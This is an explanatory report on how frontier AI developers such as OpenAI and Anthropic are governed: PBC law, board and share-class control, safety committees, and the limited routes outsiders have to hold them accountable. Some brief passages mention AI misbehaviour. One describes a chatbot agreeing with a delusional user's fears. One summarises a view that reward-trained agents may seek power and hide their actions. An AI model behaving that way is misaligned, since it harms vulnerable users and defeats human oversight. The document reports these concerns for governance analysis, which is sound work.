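# Corporate Governance of Frontier AI Developers and Their Accountability to Third Parties

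## Developers, company law and the people outside the company

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, whose interests they must serve and who can remove them. In most industries it concerns few people besides investors. It matters to more people in artificial intelligence because a few companies train the most capable ("frontier") models, and those models affect people who own no shares and have no vote.

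As of December 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI (whose flagship model is GPT-6.2 Astra), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), Alphabet's Google (Gemini 4), Meta (Muse Wonder) and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models. A flagship model is the leading model a developer sells or offers to the public, together with the products that run directly on it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Anyone who turns to company law for help with such a claim will find that most of it concerns shareholders.

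### Boards, votes and duties

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors and vote on a few major changes, such as a merger. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss management. By default each share carries one vote, but a company can issue several classes of shares with different rights to vote or to share in the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives one vote to each Class A share and almost none to Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners. The people who put up the money therefore need not be the people who hold the votes. In startups, however, investors often hold both. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually take board seats and preferred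 shares in return for their investment, and often end up with most of the votes.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Directors owe such duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before making decisions and must not use their position to enrich themselves. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the common view is that directors may look after customers, workers or the public only as a means of increasing shareholder wealth in the long run.

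Company law leaves directors more room to be careful than it seems to. Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that a board can justify spending on safety by the lawsuits and bad publicity it avoids, and that Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. An ordinary company can therefore be quite careful if its directors want it to be, but outsiders have no way to require it.

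### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders and a board, but its directors must also consider interests other than the shareholders'. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) recounts that Anthropic's founders chose the form because they thought outside laws and norms did not yet constrain AI developers, and they wanted a legal structure that committed the company to safety while it earned profits. OpenAI's for-profit company became a PBC in October 2025.

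The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (as of August 2026) requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on any group of people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its 2021 certificate instead referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. A judge seems unlikely to decide, under either wording, that a particular model release fell outside the purpose.

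The central obligation is the balancing duty in section 365(a). Directors must run the company in a way that balances

- the shareholders' financial interests,
- what is best for the people "materially affected" by what the company does, and
- the public benefit named in the charter.

Users and bystanders fall under the second of the three interests. The section does not rank or weight the interests, or set a minimum that each must receive. A board could say it had balanced all three whether it postponed a lucrative model to protect the public or released the model after briefly discussing the danger.

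A PBC must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, the facts measured against those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board picks both the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or submit to outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. A nonprofit, as Willison notes, has to file public documents with the tax authorities every year. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell doubts that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble would even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit, while Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects that selling shares to the public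 will lead to much more disclosure, because investors will ask for it.

### Who may sue over the balance

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue can bring a lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough, even if it is less than 2%.

For a company as large as Anthropic, the $2 million threshold is much easier to meet than the 2% one. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering in November at $83 a share, so $2 million comes to about 24,100 shares. A thousand small investors with 25 shares each could reach that by acting together. Under the 2% test they would need far more, since 2% of the 980 million shares in the offering would alone cost about $1.6 billion, and those shares are only part of the company's stock. If a PBC has not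 listed its shares, its critics can use only the 2% test.

Winning a case is harder than getting into court, because section 365(b) contains a safe harbour. It treats directors as having done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not normally make a director "interested". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not, for that reason alone, acted in bad faith or disloyally. Delaware companies can use their charters to shield directors from paying damages for such lesser faults.

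The first ruling to apply these provisions to directors was the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), which did not involve AI. MPower Financing, a PBC that finances student loans, was short of cash in early 2025 and close to breaching the terms of its debt. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its shares, offered a rescue that would let them convert debt into stock and raise their stake to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and then accepted the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case in July 2026.

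Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the court's reasoning. When an ordinary Delaware board sells control of a company, it must seek the best price reasonably available. A PBC board has no such duty, because maximizing the price would contradict the balancing duty. The plaintiffs could not overcome the safe harbour because they had complained about the price and had not properly alleged that the directors neglected the affected people or the public benefit. The court interpreted a decision no sensible person would approve to mean waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing in return. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that PBC boards with a sound process should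 have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, appears on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, though Sidley reads the case in much the same way.

The PBC form therefore protects directors who want to put safety ahead of money. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose board could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, whatever it thought of him as an owner. A PBC board could have taken that into account. But the form does little to make directors prioritize safety if they don't want to. Weiss, writing before the MPower ruling, knew of no reported Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's social mission, and the MPower plaintiffs did not bring one either, because they wanted a better price. Weiss quotes critics of OpenAI's restructuring who called the PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", which seems about right for people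 outside the company.

A woman whose former partner used a chatbot to plan an attack on her is plainly "materially affected" by the developer's conduct. But under section 365(b) the directors owe her no duty as a result, and under section 367 she cannot sue to enforce the requirement that they balance competing interests. Section 367 has no exception for public officials either. Even if she could buy $2 million of stock, Delaware generally lets shareholders sue on a company's behalf only over decisions made while they held shares, and any damages would go to the company. To win compensation, she needs another ground, such as product liability or negligence. The PBC statute neither removes nor expands those claims.

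### Orders, promises and answerability

It helps to separate three questions that public debate about AI companies tends to conflate: who can give orders inside the company, what the company has promised or must do, and who outside the company can hold it accountable.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both belong under the heading of orders. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake and can elect directors. The Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Neither gives members of the public a right to be heard. A stated public benefit and a published policy on dangerous capabilities are both promises, and promises vary greatly in legal weight. Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not binding.

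Answerability depends on whether a particular person, regulator or court has the power to demand an explanation, a change or a payment. A company can do well on the first two counts and poorly on this one, or the reverse. An ordinary corporation with a dominant founder and no stated mission still has to defend itself when an injured customer sues.

### The people outside

A third party is anyone outside the company whom its model affects. The practical differences among them come mostly from whether they have a contract with the developer.

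**Paying users** have a contract with the developer and have spent money on the service. An example is a bookkeeper who subscribes to a chatbot and, on its advice, files a client's tax return incorrectly.

**Free users** have usually accepted the developer's terms as well, often without reading them. A student who confides in the free version of a chatbot has paid nothing, so a financial loss can be harder to show, but the student may have far more at stake than the bookkeeper.

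**Businesses that build on the model** have a commercial contract and some control over the result. A clinic might pay for access to a model, write its own instructions for it and offer patients a booking assistant. The patients use the model, but they deal with the clinic and may not know whose model it is.

**Bystanders** never used the model or agreed to anything. They include the woman in the earlier example and a man whom a chatbot falsely describes to strangers as a convicted thief. Bystanders cannot rely on the developer's terms of service, but they also never accepted the limits on liability that such terms usually contain.

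One product can harm several of these groups at once. The suits against OpenAI include allegations of self-harm by ChatGPT users and allegations of violence that may concern people who never used it.

### What a complaint about model design is

Most complaints about chatbots concern a single mistake, such as a wrong date, a rude reply or an invented court case. Someone who complains about model design objects more broadly to how the developer trained the model or set it up to behave, and claims that the bad answer came from a tendency that will produce more of them.

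If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are poisoning him and the chatbot agrees, that bad answer might be a fluke, since the same model can respond differently to the same words. But if someone repeats the conversation fifty times with varied wording and finds that the chatbot usually resists at first and gives in by the twentieth message, while a competing model rarely does, they have the beginnings of a design complaint. The complaint is stronger with evidence that the developer could have trained or configured the model differently without ruining it for other users.

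It may be hard to establish who is responsible for the tendency. When a car brake is faulty, investigators can often find a drawing and the engineer who approved it, but a language model has no equivalent drawing. It is an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts little by little, first to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and then to produce more of the answers that human raters or other models score highly. A model can tend to agree with frightened people even if no one at the company wrote a rule telling it to. The raters may have slightly preferred agreeable answers, the collection of text may have been full of sympathetic replies, or the product's memory feature may have kept bringing the man's fears back into each new conversation. If he reached the model through another firm's app, that firm's instruction to "be supportive" may have made the difference. Several teams,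 and possibly two companies, contributed, and the developer itself may be unable to say how much each contribution mattered.

People at the developer chose what to reward in training, which behaviours to test for before release, what test results to accept and whether to withdraw the model once reports came in. These decisions leave records, such as meeting notes, test results and messages between staff, unlike the origin of a tendency inside the model. A complainant is therefore more likely to get an answer by asking what the company knew, when it knew it and what else it could have done than by trying to prove which part of the training went wrong.

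## Who controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has ultimate control of OpenAI. It appoints every member of the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that sells ChatGPT, and can replace them. That board can dismiss Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Nobody owns the Foundation, and its directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation as a charity.

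In November 2023 the directors at the top of an earlier version of this chain used their power to dismiss Altman, and lost.

### The dismissal of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, in which outside investors held equity. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and they did so on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

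OpenAI's staff decided the outcome. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* reports that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on who ran OpenAI, but together they could have left the directors in control of an organisation with only about seventy people.

The episode's implications for safety are less clear. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". An independent review cited by Stokel-Walker instead concluded that they acted because of a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, nobody has yet seen what happens when OpenAI's directors try to stop the release of a model they think is dangerous. Staff might tolerate that more easily than the firing of a popular chief executive, since it is a smaller step, but they might not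 if their shares depended on the release.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, alongside several new directors. Of the directors who removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, still has a seat.

### What the Foundation owns and what it controls

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed the revised version that October.

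When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation valued its shares at about $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes.

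The Foundation's current ownership percentage is less certain. A leaked April 2026 ownership table that Circlo describes lists it as 25.8%, and other unofficial figures are as low as 22.5%. Each time the company sells new shares to investors, the Foundation's percentage shrinks unless it buys some too.

The Foundation keeps its power over the board even as its stake shrinks, because that power comes from a special class of stock, Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which Bonta let the restructuring go ahead, sets out the rights this stock confers. As long as the Foundation holds it, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to create most kinds of new shares that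 vote on directors. Investors who buy OpenAI stock after a public listing would therefore not gain the power to choose its board unless the Foundation agreed to give up that power.

Clause 2 gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, and Delaware's summary of its own terms has the same difference. Other shareholders may therefore also have some way to remove a director. The company's certificate of incorporation should show whether they do, and anyone can order a copy from the state of Delaware.

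### The memorandum on safety decisions

Clause 8 is probably the most important clause for people outside the company. On "safety and security issues", it requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' gains or losses. On paper, this is much stricter than the balancing duty in the Delaware statute.

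The memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT agrees too readily with delusional users, and fixing it would delay a profitable release by two months. The lost revenue is irrelevant if the board regards this as a safety issue, but counts if the board regards it as a product quality issue. The mission is also broad enough to justify either delaying the release or going ahead, since a director can sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting better models sooner. Clause 12, which comes closest to a user's concerns, commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" that reduce risks to teenagers and others.

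Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI set up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI replaced it with an independent committee that could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and D'Angelo.

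Under the memorandum, the committee remains part of the Foundation and has, through a contract with the company, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release even when the model stays within "the applicable risk thresholds". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself, in its Preparedness Framework, so a committee that could only enforce them would have to rely on the company's judgement. The broader power lets the committee act when it considers a threshold too lax or finds that none covers a particular danger.

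The memorandum does not specify when the committee should use its power to stop a model, so the committee would comply whether it stopped half the models or none.

The state's own role consists mostly of being informed. The Foundation must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to

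- a change of control of the company,
- a change to the company's mission,
- a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its Class N rights, or
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

In three weeks, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but has no veto. Individual releases aren't on the list, so this agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell the state before it launches a model. The company's senior people must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, but the only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI. A user or bystander who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can tell the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

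Delaware's terms are close to California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same control over directors, the same rule on safety decisions and the same power to halt a release. It adds advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the department notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Third parties therefore have a legal representative in Delaware, although the attorney general does not take instructions from them.

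### Counting the directors

The Foundation can check the company only if their boards would sometimes disagree, but the two boards have mostly the same members. The count below is based on the two organisations' own announcements.

| Date | Change | Foundation directors | Those without a vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Restructuring | 8 | 1 (Kolter) |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join both boards | 10 | 1 (Kolter) |
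| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board | 11 | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw their appointment to the board as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for public investors.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also direct the company. They would be voting on their own seats if the Foundation's board considered replacing the company's directors, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of their votes for a simple majority. The SSC is only slightly better balanced. Kolter and Christiano have no vote at the company, but D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman do, so members with company seats still outnumber those without unless the Foundation has changed the committee's other members.

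Delaware and California had both asked for a second separate director within a year, but they worded the requirement differently. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that. Under California's clause 14, "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the company's board, whereas Christiano was a newcomer. OpenAI's own page fits this reading, since it described a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Even OpenAI's critics accept that the appointment met the requirement, but under the stricter reading eight directors would now sit on both boards instead of nine.

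### Paul Christiano's reasons

Christiano is an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer at the company.

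In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he joined because he thinks OpenAI could considerably reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI if it "rises to the occasion". He expects that AI could soon automate AI research, perhaps within months or perhaps only after several years, and that each improvement would then speed up the next. Developers train their AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they do. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warns that these numbers express a belief and not a precise model. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

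He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. That is sensible advice for judging his own appointment too. His appointment puts someone on the SSC who understands the technical evidence and has publicly stated how worried he is, but he doesn't have the votes to act alone.

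### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI a year after the restructuring and concluded that it had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The site's count of directors matches the Foundation's announcements.

A second complaint is that the directors have too little time. The campaign cites Not For Private Gain, a coalition that in November 2025 questioned how much a handful of part-time directors could realistically do. Public biographies confirm that the committee's members have other work. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists some of it: D'Angelo runs Quora, Kolter runs a university department, and Nakasone founded a security institute at Vanderbilt University. In June 2026 the Foundation had not yet found an executive director. Large companies normally have part-time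 directors, but most don't ask them to check the safety tests of a product that changes every few weeks. How well the committee can do this depends on its staff and on how early it sees the evidence.

The campaign's third charge concerns the personal financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. According to the site, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. The site puts Altman's stake in Helion Energy, from which OpenAI has discussed buying power, at about $1.7 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI startup that the site describes as an OpenAI partner. The campaign bases these claims on court filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit and on press reports. It also says that a committee of the US House of Representatives has opened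 an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings.

If the figures are right, D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras is a particular concern for third parties because he sits on the committee that can halt a release. Cerebras supplies chips and does better when OpenAI grows quickly, so D'Angelo would have a personal reason not to slow OpenAI down. Even then, the figures wouldn't prove that anyone made a bad decision for personal gain. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors, but OpenAI's board decides who counts as independent.

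OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This has some merit, because directors who attend only the nonprofit's meetings may learn about a problem late. To reduce that risk for the SSC's chair, the memorandum lets the chair attend all the company's board meetings and receive the directors' papers. It also requires directors who sit on both boards to take a yearly course on their duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to teach.

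Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But with so many shared directors, she said, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A possible counterexample is the nonprofit's attempt to do so in 2023, which lasted four days.

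### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and later asked the court to remove Altman from the board. A win could have changed who controls OpenAI.

In May 2026 a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she found so much evidence for the jury's conclusion that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot".

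The structure therefore stands, but no court has decided whether OpenAI treated the charity properly. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Free Press Journal reported, but his appeal would have to overcome the deadline before a court could consider that question. An ordinary user is unlikely to get a ruling that a co-founder and major donor could not, so the two attorneys general are best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

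### Could the guardians do too much?

Most of OpenAI's critics fear that the Foundation will be too timid, but Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, argue that it could also be too bold. They think investors and the mission can both suffer under "self-appointed mission guardians", their term for people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission.

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it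 needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the sales they had wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter call the danger of such an outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk". They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board nearly wiped out the investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing firms. In their view, the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the Foundation still appoints every director and investors cannot remove it. They contrast this with Anthropic, whose shareholders can abolish its trust if a large enough majority agrees.

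The argument fits Ben & Jerry's better than it fits OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors openly acted on their mission. If OpenAI's directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, they did what boards without a mission sometimes do. A conventional startup board might have faced the same revolt if its staff owned valuable shares and a rich company was ready to hire them. It's also hard to show that OpenAI became less safe as a result. Researchers left, but after the crisis OpenAI set up the committee with the power to delay launches. The argument also rests on only two collapses, which is a small sample.

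The bigger difficulty is that the two boards share directors. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation has placed nearly all its directors on the company's board, and treat this as part of the guardians' power over the business. Critics think the overlap gives the business power over the Foundation. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the chief executive and eight other company directors hold nine of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board. Such a board looks far more likely to use its power over the company too little than too much.

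The theory is useful for analyzing the SSC, which could still surprise investors. Its members know that if they halted a flagship model on which the company's revenue depended, employees and shareholders might react much as they did in 2023. A committee that expects a fight over every large intervention may reserve its power for catastrophes and allow smaller harms, including the kind that cause most user complaints. Fried and Reiter also consider costs mainly from the investors' side, whereas someone a model might injure would accept a large loss of market value to prevent the injury.

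### What anyone can check

The memorandum and Delaware's list of commitments are both public in full. The Foundation announces new directors, so anyone can repeat the count above, and its yearly tax filing gives the value of its stake. Under Clause 17, the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more often than Delaware's PBC statute requires, but OpenAI chooses how to measure that progress.

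Most of the SSC's work is not public. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish the committee's votes, its reasons for them or the evidence it sees. The attorney general receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but there is no duty to release that contract or what OpenAI tells the state in their regular meetings. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

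A stock market listing would make some of this information public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 and may list in 2027. Before it sells shares, OpenAI must publish a version of the statement that describes the rights of each class of stock, names the largest owners and discloses significant deals in which directors or executives have a personal interest. That should settle what percentage the Foundation owns and let outsiders check the campaign's claims about Cerebras and Helion. It might not reveal whether the committee has ever held back a model.

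## Who controls Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Control of Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX depends on who holds which class of stock, whereas a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors. The most powerful classes belong mainly to founders and, at Anthropic, also to a trust.

### How share classes decide control

A class of stock with extra votes per share can let a founder control a company while owning much less than half of it. If every share carried one vote, the founder would need about half of the shares to be sure of control. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds another 20 shares with ten votes each. The founder owns a sixth of the company but casts 200 of the 300 votes, and would still have a majority if the company sold 99 more ordinary shares to other people.

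Whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually elect the directors and defeat any proposal from other shareholders. A majority holder can't order staff to release or withdraw a model, but can replace directors who refuse to give that order.

Such structures are common among technology companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse them. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Ritter's return figures don't show whether founders with secure control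 treat outsiders better or worse.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and the final version on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. The company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
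| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust chooses its four directors in a separate election, so the founders' 50.1% majority in the general vote doesn't let them elect the whole board, and the trust's four seats don't count toward a general vote.

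Two of the three general seats belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. The trust's appointees are Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps resigned from the trust's fourth seat in May 2026, and it was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026).

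That vacancy left the trust without a majority. Yasmin Razavi, elected by preferred shareholders, then held the third general seat, so the board had three directors from the trust and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trust had the right to fill the empty seat and gain a majority.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the final prospectus also limits the trust by requiring additional approval for one of its four seats. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors.

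Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic but have no general vote. Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, have more influence through their contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. Its supplier contracts determine when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a business partner can have a lot of influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

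### The founders' share in numbers

The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member. The company told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

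If the Founder LLC supports a proposal and every Class A share votes against it, the proposal passes by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned investors in the October prospectus that Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of a vote or of a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund, so it has roughly 17 billion shares in total. The fund, Amazon and Google hold about a third of that total as Class N shares, which leaves at most about 11.3 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 15% of those, which adds about seven percentage points to their 50.1%. The 980 million shares in the public offering carry a little over 4% of the general vote. These figures are rough, and both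 the founders' additional votes and the public offering's share would be higher if other investors hold more Class N shares.

The LLC votes its share as a majority of its members decides. Any four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't form a majority, the LLC's share is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so when Class A splits 60 to 40, the LLC's share does too.

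| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (49.9%) | 29.94% | 19.96% |
| Class F (50.1%) | 30.06% | 20.04% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

If the founders deadlock, ordinary shareholders decide the matter as if the founders' share did not exist. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so the founders can deadlock only if one abstains, or if one has left and the other six divide evenly. Even then, the founders' own Class A shares count towards the result.

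A founder can lose membership of Anthropic's Founder LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the LLC can remove a member for cause, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’ to promote public* (2026). But Lichtenberg calculates that founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep their say.

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If a fifth founder left on 1 March and no successor filled a vacancy, the share would end on 30 May. Until then, it keeps its full voting weight however few founders remain, so if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

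Public investors would gain less from the end of Class F than they might expect. The board would divide into three groups, each with a three-year term, so investors could replace only some of the directors in any year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would keep choosing most of the board, with no founders' bloc to oppose it.

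### Who can override the trust

Anthropic designed the trust with what it called "failsafe" provisions, under which stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about the company's earlier charters, quotes Anthropic's description of these provisions and treats the size of the supermajorities as the most important thing the charters revealed. In June 2026, Fortune called the investors' power to terminate the trust a "kill switch".

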